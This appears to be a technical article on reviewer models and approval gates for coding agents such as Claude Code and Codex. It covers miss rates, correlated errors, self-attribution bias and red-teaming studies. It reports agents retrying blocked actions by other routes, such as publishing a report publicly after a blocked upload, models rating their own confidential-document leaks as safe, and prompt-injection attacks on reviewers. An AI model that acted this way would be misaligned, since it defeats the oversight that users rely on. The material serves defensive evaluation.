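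In most Claude Code sessions, when the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives only the name of the matching rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". If an action fails and the agent tries an alternative, the alternative needs its own check. In one case Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the publication, and the software asked the user what to do next.

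Each new attempt at a harmful action gives the reviewer another chance to approve it by mistake. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure should be lower because the same reviewer probably judges similar commands alike. The risk is still a good reason for the limits described earlier, which stop either agent after three denials in a row or a larger number in total.

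These limits work best when somebody is there to respond. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end the process if it reached a limit in a run with no user interface, such as an overnight job. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This means a few false blocks don't end a long job, but it also lets an agent that has misunderstood its task, or is following a planted instruction, keep making attempts. Anyone who runs such jobs should consider adding a limit that ends the run.

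Claude Code handles deletions of critical locations, such as the user's home folder, differently because a person may not be at the keyboard. The terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, the software denies the command and the agent continues. After three unanswered prompts, the software immediately denies further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message.

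The system also needs to distinguish a missing answer from the reviewer from a denial. Codex reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Otherwise, the agent might abandon a sound plan because of a slow connection.

Users can also override a denial. In Codex, the user picks the denied action from a list and approves one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. This is safer than an allow rule because a hurried decision about one command doesn't apply to later ones.

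### Changing only the authorisation

The misses in Claude Code raise the more general question of whether a reviewer model responds to permission or only to how dangerous an action looks. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Operation, Different Permission* by keeping the action fixed and changing only the evidence that authorises it. In one case, a worker named Leah, who may issue refunds of up to $100, wants to refund $75 to a customer's card. The refund is allowed while her permission is active and forbidden once someone has withdrawn it.

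The researchers wrote fifty scenarios with AI assistance, covering payments, medical records, software, research and business documents. Each scenario presents one action in four contexts, two lawful and two forbidden, so a reviewer that always allows or always blocks gets half of them wrong. Three people with security experience labelled the 200 contexts independently and agreed on 186 before discussing the rest. The test used forty of the scenarios, or 160 contexts.

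| Reviewer | Forbidden actions allowed (of 80) | Lawful actions allowed (of 80) | No usable decision (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard (OpenAI) | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without reasoning | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo Guardrails, running Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | 58 | 76 | 12 |
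| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

Two of the eight models made no mistakes, so a model can follow permission closely when the evidence states it clearly. Qwen3Guard, which uses a fixed list of unsafe content types, allowed nearly everything. A content filter is unsuited to checking permission because a refund isn't unsafe content, whoever issues it.

The test didn't include the reviewers in Claude Code or Codex. It is easier than their work in that each context supplied the policy and the relevant grants in writing, and the model judged one action at a time. A reviewer that judges Leah's refund correctly could still wrongly treat "clean up the PR" as consent, because nobody has written down what those words permit.

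The researchers also found that a malfunctioning reviewer can look strict if developers count only the forbidden actions it blocks. They asked Qwen3.5-9B to list the policy's requirements and its evidence along with its decision. It let no forbidden action through, but 125 of its 160 answers were malformed and contained no usable decision, so the software blocked those actions by default. Only 10 of the 80 lawful actions ran. When the researchers forced the model's output into a valid format, every answer became usable, 71 lawful actions ran, and still no forbidden action ran.

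The repaired reviewer allowed thirteen more lawful actions than a prompt that asked only for a decision, but it also refused two that the prompt had let through, including Leah's refund. A higher total can therefore hide the loss of an important request. The same reviewer's decisions can also vary between runs. In three runs with random variation in the output, the decision-only prompt let through 3, 0 and 14 forbidden actions. Jing and colleagues recommend choosing in advance a set of legitimate requests that must keep working and checking each one after every change to the reviewer.

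They then tested combinations of reviewers on 1,215 access requests taken from public examples, where the software that enforces the rules supplies the correct answer. A combination approved a request only if every reviewer in it did. Qwen3.5-27B alone wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests and correctly approved 757 of 767 lawful ones. Adding Safeguard removed the one wrong approval but blocked 171 more lawful requests. Qwen3.5-9B alone made 261 wrong approvals, and adding the 27B model removed all but one of them while blocking eight more lawful requests. But the 27B model alone also made only one wrong approval, and it approved 109 more lawful requests than the pair did, so adding the 9B model to it only increased the number of lawful requests blocked.

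## Choosing a reviewer that makes different mistakes

A second reviewer helps only if it catches harmful actions the first missed. When Jing and colleagues paired a large reviewer model with a smaller one from the same family, the smaller model caught nothing the large one had missed.

### The joint miss rate

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful actions, and an action runs only if both allow it. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer misses a fifth of what got past the first, so 4% of harmful actions get past both. If they always miss the same actions, 20% get past both and the second reviewer achieves nothing. Real pairs usually fall somewhere in between. For miss rates a and b, the share of harmful actions that both reviewers miss is

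joint misses = ab + r × √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

where r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers miss exactly the same actions. The first term is the joint miss rate of two independent reviewers, and the second is what the correlation adds. For two miss rates of 20%, the square root comes to 0.16, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 4% + 8% = 12%. Someone who assumed independence would expect a third of that.

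The table shows the joint misses when the first reviewer misses 20%.

| Second reviewer misses | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| 50% | 10% | 15% | 20% |

A good second reviewer whose mistakes are fairly similar to the first's (10% misses, r = 0.5) leaves fewer problems that both miss than a poor one whose mistakes are unrelated (50% misses, r = 0). In the bottom right cell, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed.

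In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers were a weak but nearly independent check. The correlation between their misses and the reviewer model's was only about 0.09, but they caught so few commands that they would have added almost nothing to what the model stopped.

Misses can be correlated even if the reviewers share no flaws. Suppose that half of all harmful actions are obvious and nobody misses them, while each reviewer independently misses 40% of the subtle half. Each reviewer then misses 20% overall. Both miss 16% of the subtle half, or 8% of all harmful actions, which is twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent overall. A forced push that seems to fit a vague request is hard for any reviewer to judge, so using a model from another company won't eliminate the correlation.

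### When a model judges its own action

The simplest second check is to ask the acting model itself how risky its command is. This takes little extra computation, because the server can reuse what it has already computed for the conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, by comparing ratings of the same action in different places in the conversation. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message in a new session. In the other arrangements, it appeared in the model's own turn, and the model rated it either in the same response or in answer to a follow-up question.

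All ten models showed some tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own, though not in every test. The researchers call this self-attribution bias.

In the coding test, models wrote patches (small code changes) for known bugs, and the researchers ran each project's tests to see which patches worked. They then scored the models' ratings of the patches by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one, counting a tie as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Ratings made in a new session scored 0.99. The score fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in answer to a follow-up question, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same response as the patch. At 0.89, the model ranks about 11 pairs in 100 the wrong way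 round, compared with one in 100 in a new session. Ratings rose most for failing patches, which are the ones a reviewer needs to catch.

Some individual shifts were much larger. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new session, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals towards greater caution were five to ten times rarer. In one of the coding settings, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that implemented planted instructions.

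Naming the author had little effect by itself. In a new session, a model's average ratings of an insecure patch usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Deleting the author's name therefore won't remove the bias, and letting the model reason more didn't consistently reduce it either. Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the action and the relevant record into a new session. Claude Code and Codex already use a separate reviewer, which should avoid most of the problem, and Claude Code also hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer.

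Developers can easily miss this bias because they often test a reviewer on stored examples from other models or people. In the coding tests, the bias appeared mainly when a model rated output it had actually generated, so stored examples would make self-review look more reliable than it is. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches as though they were its own earlier output. The experiments used short, simple tasks, and the size of the effect in a session of several hundred steps is unknown.

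### Mistakes that models share

A model can be too lenient towards its own mistakes even when it reviews them in a new session. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Each reviewer judged wrong answers from six models in a new session, without knowing which model had written them. Reviewers were consistently more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even after the analysis accounted for some reviewers being more lenient overall and some models' errors being easier to accept. One plausible reason is that the gap in knowledge that causes a mistake also prevents the model from noticing it.

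Different models also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

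The 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err, whereas the r in the formula depends on how often they err on the same questions. The 60% still matters for review, because a reviewer that would have given the same wrong answer will probably accept it. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

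Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The most capable candidate for reviewer may therefore also be one of the most similar to the agent. Choosing a model from a different company doesn't guarantee different mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no published connection between them. The multiple-choice format may exaggerate how alike models are, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, and a reviewer of actions doesn't choose from a list of answers.

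Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that choosing a less similar reviewer still helps. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions, and calculated how much accuracy would improve if software kept requesting new answers until the reviewer accepted one. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the reviewer accepts 50 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. About 83% of the accepted answers are then right, which is 23 percentage points higher than without the reviewer.

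Review helped least when a model reviewed its own answers and generally helped most when the reviewer came from a different model family. The more similar the two models' answers were, the more wrong answers the reviewer accepted. The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from self-review, perhaps because they had already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from two older families.

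Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although one company makes both. Their result therefore supports using a model that answers differently, even if it comes from the same developer. The study also used problems with known right answers, so it doesn't show whether dissimilar models are better at catching each other's mistakes about what a user has authorised.

### Reviewing finished code

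A reviewer of finished code has advantages over one at an approval gate because it can examine the whole change and run it. OpenAI uses such a reviewer on every pull request inside the company, where agents produce more code than people can check closely. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how they built it.

Most earlier attempts gave the model little more than the diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes. A function can look correct in the diff and still break another file that depends on it. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the whole repository and let it run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

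OpenAI tuned the reviewer for precision, which is the share of its comments that are correct. In exchange it accepted a modest loss of recall, the catch rate. The researchers' reason was that developers will bypass a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. In their calculation, a comment is worth making if

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F > 0

where P is the chance that the comment is correct, S what a correct comment saves, V the cost of checking it, and F the additional cost of a false alarm. Suppose that catching a bug early saves $90, checking the comment costs $7.50 and a false alarm wastes another $7.50. The comment is then worth making if it has at least a 15% chance of being right. A correct comment about a typing error in somebody's private notes saves almost nothing, so the reviewer should leave it out.

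These priorities don't suit an approval gate, where a missed deletion can do far more harm than a false alarm. Claude Code's fast filter has the opposite priorities and blocks when in doubt. A code review without comments means only that the reviewer found nothing it was confident enough to mention, and OpenAI warns teams against treating it as a guarantee. Teams can change the reviewer's priorities by adding instructions to the project.

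By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. These figures show that many comments were useful, but they don't measure the share of bugs the reviewer caught, because they leave out every bug it didn't mention.

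The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so shared mistakes are a particular concern. OpenAI considers the 46% and 53% similar enough to suggest that the reviewer is still effective on code written by the same model. In a test on known bugs, however, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code, and limiting its reasoning reduced its performance more on Codex's code. Shared blind spots could explain this, but Codex's bugs may also be harder to find. Testing a reviewer from another company would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the researchers don't report doing so.

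### A new session or a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) compares same-model and cross-model review of 30 texts by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each text contained five planted errors, for a total of 150. Opus reviewed the texts both in the original session and in new ones. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash also reviewed them, and a program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

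No reviewer was clearly the best. Song scores them by F1, which combines precision and recall. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% and Opus in a new session 28.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini Flash scored 24.0%, below the 27.1% for Opus in the original session. Opus scored lowest, at 21.7%, when asked to look again in the same conversation. This was the only result that differed significantly from that of Opus in a new session.

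Two reviews by Opus, each in a new session, found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The gap is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 22. In both pairs, the first Opus review found 56 errors. The second Opus review added 8, and the GPT-5.4 review added 29.

GPT-5.4 may have added more only because it was the better reviewer. It found 64 errors by itself, while the three new-session reviews by Opus found 56, 37 and 29. Comparing the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 is a fairer test of whether using a different model matters. On the 29 texts that allowed this comparison, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference is 4 percentage points, with an interval from −2 to 10, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a different model from that of a more capable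 one.

The mixed pair's mistakes were also correlated (r of about 0.3). The two reviewers missed 65 of the same errors, while independent reviewers with the same individual miss rates would have shared about 54. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer caught only two more errors.

A different model raised some false alarms of its own. By a rough keyword count, about 9% of the false alarms from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, most often a claim that some tool or feature didn't exist. The best choice may also depend on the material. Opus in a new session scored highest on code, but on tutorials every review by another company's model outscored every review by Opus. Song didn't test these differences for statistical significance.

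The evidence behind these numbers is thin. The study is a single-author preprint that has not been formally peer reviewed. The records of the Opus reviews contain no raw model output, so nobody can verify them. Song excluded one set of same-session reviews after discovering that 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. The texts were in Korean and the matching program looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have undercounted what Opus found. Song repeated the comparison on an older public dataset and found no detectable advantage for the mixed pair. The study gives some support to adding a capable second reviewer, but much less to the idea that it must come from another company.

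### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the original order without knowing the first nurse's result. In a primed check, the second nurse has already heard that result or seen how the first nurse reached it.

An observational study by Westbrook and colleagues in a children's hospital distinguished between independent and primed checks. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses there carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Primed checks did not significantly reduce errors compared with a check by one nurse. According to the summary in IVTeam's *double checking and medication administration errors full text*, they took an average of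 6.4 minutes each, which amounts to 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

Independent checks were too rare in that hospital to show whether they work better. Evidence from elsewhere is also limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies and identified three of good quality. One found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. However, Zhao and colleagues cite research in which independent checks detected more dosing errors than primed ones.

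Primed checks persist partly because a rule can require two people to sign without requiring each to make their own judgement. Nurses interviewed for *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* blamed a lack of staff and time, and some thought a full second check was pointless for a familiar drug. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

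A software reviewer won't skip looking up the original order because it is tired, but a designer can easily prime it by showing it another reviewer's verdict. Song describes an earlier pilot in which each review stage could see the previous stage's conclusions, and the later stages simply agreed. The second reviewer should therefore receive the user's request and the exact action, and record its own decision before it sees anyone else's.

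### A procedure for choosing the reviewer

The first step is to run the review in a new session, which is the easiest improvement and removes the best-documented bias. The reviewer can be any model, including the one that proposed the action. It still needs the user's own messages to judge whether the user gave permission. If the agent revises its proposal after a denial, the new version needs another new session so that the reviewer doesn't see its own earlier verdict.

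The next step is to compare how well the candidates catch harmful actions of the kind the agent might take. A reviewer much weaker than the agent is a poor choice even if its mistakes are different. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check difficult mathematical proofs, found that Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were stronger at the task. All three models spotted Sonnet's errors more easily than those of the stronger models. A team that upgrades its agent should therefore reconsider the reviewer at the same time, since the existing reviewer may be too weak to check the new agent.

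If several candidates are about equally capable, one from a different developer is preferable. The evidence for this step is weaker, so the candidates should be tested on the same set of harmful actions, counting how many get past both the existing check and the new one. The best candidate is the one with the fewest of these shared misses, regardless of developer, as long as it doesn't block much more legitimate work. A reviewer from another developer may need a short description of the company's tools so that it doesn't report them as nonexistent. Using one also means sending parts of the session to a second company, which some organisations won't allow.

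Finally, a test or a lookup is better than a model's opinion wherever it can answer the question. Lu and colleagues found that review helped most on problems such as Sudoku, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, and least on factual questions, where the reviewer needs the same knowledge as the model it checks. Ordinary software can easily answer many questions about an agent's action, for example by running the project's tests or listing the commits that a forced push would remove. Someone other than the agent should write the tests, because an agent that has misunderstood a task may write tests with the same misunderstanding. A test can't determine what a user meant by "clean up the PR". If that is still unclear after the lookups, the software should ask the user.

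## Testing the checks before relying on them

To compare candidate reviewers, or to decide how far to trust the one that comes with a product, a tester needs a set of actions for which the right answers are already known. The results depend heavily on which actions are chosen. Published tests of Claude Code's two-stage reviewer have produced miss rates from 5.7% to 81%.

### Collecting the test cases

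Harmless actions are easy to find in an organisation's own logs, and real ones are better than invented ones because they include the long histories and odd file names of ordinary work. *SWE-BENIGN* (2026), for example, contains 4,000 tool calls drawn at random from about 96,000 that Claude Code had made for users who had switched off approval prompts. The sample covers only 61 people, and the ten busiest users account for two thirds of the full pool. A false-block rate measured on this sample therefore applies to a few dozen heavy users rather than to developers in general.

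Cleaning the logs can also distort a result. *SWE-BENIGN* leaves out actions with very long histories, and in a check on the wider pool, a reviewer blocked 2.2% of those actions, compared with 1.2% of the rest. Nobody has yet labelled the 4,000 calls for harm, so some may not be benign despite the collection's name. A person should look at each blocked action before counting it as a false block.

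Recorded examples of real harmful actions are scarce, because an agent has to attempt something dangerous and somebody has to notice and record it. Anthropic had only 52 when it measured the 17% miss rate, so every refusal and incident is worth saving, along with the conversation that led to it. A team should also have someone read a random sample of the actions its checks allowed, because a record of stopped actions leaves out the harmful ones that nobody caught.

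Constructed cases fill the gaps. Jing and colleagues use pairs of cases in which the action stays the same and only the permission changes, which show whether a reviewer responds to authorisation. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) uses 313 cases, including 54 ordinary operations, 74 openly dangerous ones and 122 disguised ones. In another 31, something changes after the approval or the approval itself is not genuine. The other 32 break part of the safety system, for example by removing its policy file, to see whether it then blocks actions or lets them through. The researchers fixed the set before they tested any version of their system and never changed it. A team that edits its cases after seeing the results will probably end up with a set that its own reviewer passes.

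Harmful test cases need to run somewhere safe. *CodeIPI*, which tests how coding agents respond to prompt injection, uses a container with no network connection and plants fake secrets in it, so that a leak can be detected without exposing real secrets.

### Scoring each action

For every action, the tester records whether it should have run, whether it did run, and which check handled it. Someone should decide the right answer from the user's messages and the facts about the target before seeing the reviewer's answer. Two people should label the difficult cases independently, since they may well disagree about what an instruction like "clean up the PR" permits.

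The record should include actions that never reach the reviewer. Under Claude Code's rules, only 2,110 of the 4,000 calls in *SWE-BENIGN* would go to a reviewer. The other 1,890 are file reads and edits, which the software would allow without review. If the reviewer blocked 21 calls in error, its false-block rate would be 1.0% of the calls it judged but 0.5% of all calls. The choice of denominator matters more for harmful actions, because a miss rate that leaves out those the reviewer never saw makes the whole system look safer than it is.

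Any report should give misses and false blocks together, because a developer can lower misses by making the reviewer stricter, or false blocks by making it more lenient. False blocks eventually reduce safety too, since frustrated users may switch the check off or, as Jing and colleagues note, grant much broader permissions.

A timeout or an unreadable answer from the reviewer also stops an action, but it isn't a judgement, so it needs its own column in the results. If an agent tries a blocked command five times, one mistake is counted as five blocked actions, so the results should also include the number of tasks affected.

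### What a small sample can show

Suppose that x of n harmful actions get through, so that the observed miss rate is p = x/n. A standard 95% interval for the true rate, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For nine misses in 52 cases, the observed miss rate p is 17.3% and the interval runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. The same result could come from a reviewer that misses one harmful action in eleven or from one that misses three in ten.

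A check may also miss nothing in a test and still have a fairly high miss rate. If the true rate is q, the chance of no misses in n harmful cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n. To show a miss rate below 5%, a team needs 59 harmful cases without a miss, and to show a rate below 1% it needs 299. *CodeIPI* reports no false alarms on its ten harmless cases, which by the same calculation is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 26%.

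These formulas treat every result as a separate piece of evidence, which repeated tries of one case are not. In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned, the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against a Claude model in auto mode. If all 720 were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. If the ten tries of a scenario always ended alike, there would be only 72 observations and the bound would be about 4%. For cases in between, the effective number of observations is

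n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of tries per scenario and ρ the correlation between their outcomes. With ρ at 0.5, the 720 attempts are worth about 131, and the bound is 2.3%. Repeating a scenario shows how much the agent's behaviour varies, but a tester with a limited budget usually learns more from a new scenario.

### Decoys for human approvers

Measuring a person's catch rate requires requests that the person ought to refuse, and waiting for real ones would be slow and dangerous. A workplace can use decoys instead, adapting the design of the study with 1,053 testers, in which the software changed only the text of a prompt, so approving it did no damage. At a real gate, the decoy replaces a genuine request that the approver hasn't seen, so the software should also reveal the decoy after the approver answers and then ask about the genuine action.

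Staff should know that decoys exist, or someone will start investigating a break-in that never happened, but they shouldn't know when to expect one. Decoys also have to be fairly rare, because people who see them every day will look harder than usual, and the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate in ordinary use.

A team that sends each of 30 approvers two decoys a month gets 60 results. If the approvers refuse half of the decoys, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 38% to 62%, or wider if some people refuse every decoy and others refuse none. This is precise enough to reveal an approval step that barely works, but two decoys are too few to assess an individual. The team should also track how many genuine harmless requests the same people refuse, since an approver who refused everything would catch every decoy.

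### Unclear requests on shared systems

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to test auto mode. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, describe their study as the first independent evaluation of the system. The requests were to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files, and most left their limits unclear. Some named one exact target, while others only hinted, as in "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each request, a fixed rule listed the authorised targets based on the ticket number, owner and environment.

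The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in containers with stand-ins for the real tools and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus then labelled each one by comparing its targets with the list.

| | Unsafe actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the reviewer judged | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
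| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

The 95% interval for the 81.0% is 73.8% to 87.4%, after allowing for the likeness of actions that come from one request.

File edits made up 36.8% of all the actions, partly because of how the researchers built the test. They kept the lists of jobs, services and stored objects in files inside the project folder, and agents that couldn't find the expected command edited those files instead. The test counted such an edit as cancelling the job, though on most real clusters editing a local file would cancel nothing. But some teams control live systems through project files, and for them the gap is real. The task of clearing out stored files accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, many of them edits of this kind. Without that task, the miss rate is 64% (37 of 58).

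The 70.3% is harder to excuse, because the reviewer judged those actions and allowed most of them. It probably allowed some because it doesn't see tool results and so often can't determine who owns a job. Ji and colleagues suspect that it relies on the size of an operation instead. It missed 94.4% of the unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request covered a wide range. They call this evidence exploratory, and they mistakenly say that the intervals for the two rates don't overlap. The interval for the 94.4% rate starts at 83.3%, and the interval for the 77.6% rate ends at 88.9%. The reviewer blocked more actions, both safe and unsafe, when the target was a production system or otherwise high-impact. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, and its false-block rate rose from 9% to 35%.

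The same agent safely completed 29.7% of the tasks in a run without permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode. The difference is four tasks out of 128 and could easily be chance.

A person checked 50 of the model's labels and disagreed with six. Reversing those six lowers the overall miss rate only to 79.6%, but the same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would put about 30 labels in doubt. The disputed labels concerned edits with no clear target or with an authorised one, so the broad result should still hold. Anthropic's August announcement doesn't mention the study, and the reviewer still doesn't check most file edits inside a project.

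### Deliberate attacks inserted into coding sessions

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks red-teaming the reviewer, which means attacking it with the developer's consent to find weaknesses. According to its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the testers inserted harmful steps of differing severity into records of real coding sessions and also used existing test sets such as MonitoringBench. They gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations.

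Anthropic responded mainly by adding the repository checks described earlier, which give the reviewer more facts. Apollo then retested the reviewer on attacks Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

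The unseen attacks are the better guide because Anthropic had worked from the shared ones. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, the reported changes would lower it to about 8%, so the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Neither company gives the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. The companies also don't give a false-block rate for the new version. The added facts should have made the reviewer more accurate, but part of the improvement could have come from blocking more actions overall, including harmless ones.

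Neither company says in its account who paid for the work. Apollo is developing a monitoring product, Watcher, and invites other developers to commission similar tests, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such tests are useful.

Apollo's account also shows why test cases can be hard to label. An agent may introduce a risky change in one step and publish it several steps later. A reviewer that waits for publication interrupts harmless work less often but has fewer chances to stop the change. The tester has to decide before the test whether allowing the earlier step counts as a miss.

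### The commissioned comparison with Codex

Anthropic hired another company, Trajectory Labs, to run the 72 prompt-injection scenarios. Trajectory withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and counted an attempt as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data. Anthropic published the success rates.

| | Permission checks off | Reviewer on |
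|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Even with the checks off, the Claude models resisted almost every attack, so the reviewer had little left to stop. The 0% therefore mostly reflects the models' own resistance. In Codex, turning the reviewer on reduced successful attacks by about 69%, though the sandbox may explain some of the drop.

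The 720 attempts per model include repeated tries of the same scenarios, so the gap between the two products is less certain than that number suggests. If tries of the same scenario always had the same outcome, the 95% interval for Codex's 5.83% would be about 2% to 14%, and Claude Code's rate could be as high as 4%. Trajectory used its own browser connection for both products, so the test did not include the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. The test compared Claude Code 2.1.205 with Codex 0.144.5, and Anthropic says OpenAI released a newer version of its reviewer shortly before the announcement, which could change the result.

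The testers fixed all the attacks in advance, after tuning them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker targeting the current system can keep adjusting. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the security blogger wunderwuzzi (2026) reported success rates of 60% to 80% in a small number of attempts against Opus 5 in auto mode. This is compatible with Trajectory's 0%, because the 4% bound applies only to attacks like the 72 in the test. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, had already asked for more independent confirmation the day after Anthropic published its figures.

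### Harm in flagged production sessions

Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Serious harm meant a grade of at least 7 on a scale from 0 (a reversible change to local files) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Anthropic reports that the share was higher with manual approval at every severity level it tested. The sessions came only from accounts that allow Anthropic to analyse their data.

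These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 5,000 in auto mode. At the published percentages, 63 sessions with manual approval and 120 in auto mode would have been seriously harmful, so auto mode would have had more seriously harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. The real counts may show the opposite, but we can't tell from the percentages alone.

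Users who keep manual approval for their riskier work also distort the comparison. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at its customer Nuro who uses auto mode for all his coding but switches to manual approval when the agent reviews colleagues' pull requests. A fairer study would assign the mode at random, or at least compare the same users on similar tasks, and would report harm per session or per action.

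### Why the results differ

Each percentage for Claude Code answers a different question.

| Test | Version | Cases | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's employees | March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | Actions missed | 17% |
| Anthropic's synthetic data leaks | March 2026 | 1,000 generated attempts | Attempts missed | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues | April 2026 | 142 unsafe actions, mostly after unclear requests | Actions allowed, including those that skipped the reviewer | 81.0% |
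| Apollo Research | After Anthropic's changes | Attacks inserted into coding sessions | Attacks missed | 7% |
| Study with 1,053 testers | Not stated | Plainly dangerous commands | Commands allowed | 11% |
| Trajectory Labs | July 2026 | 72 injection scenarios, ten tries each | Attempts that defeated the agent and all its defences | 0% |
| Flagged sessions | May and June 2026 | Real use | Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 2.4% |

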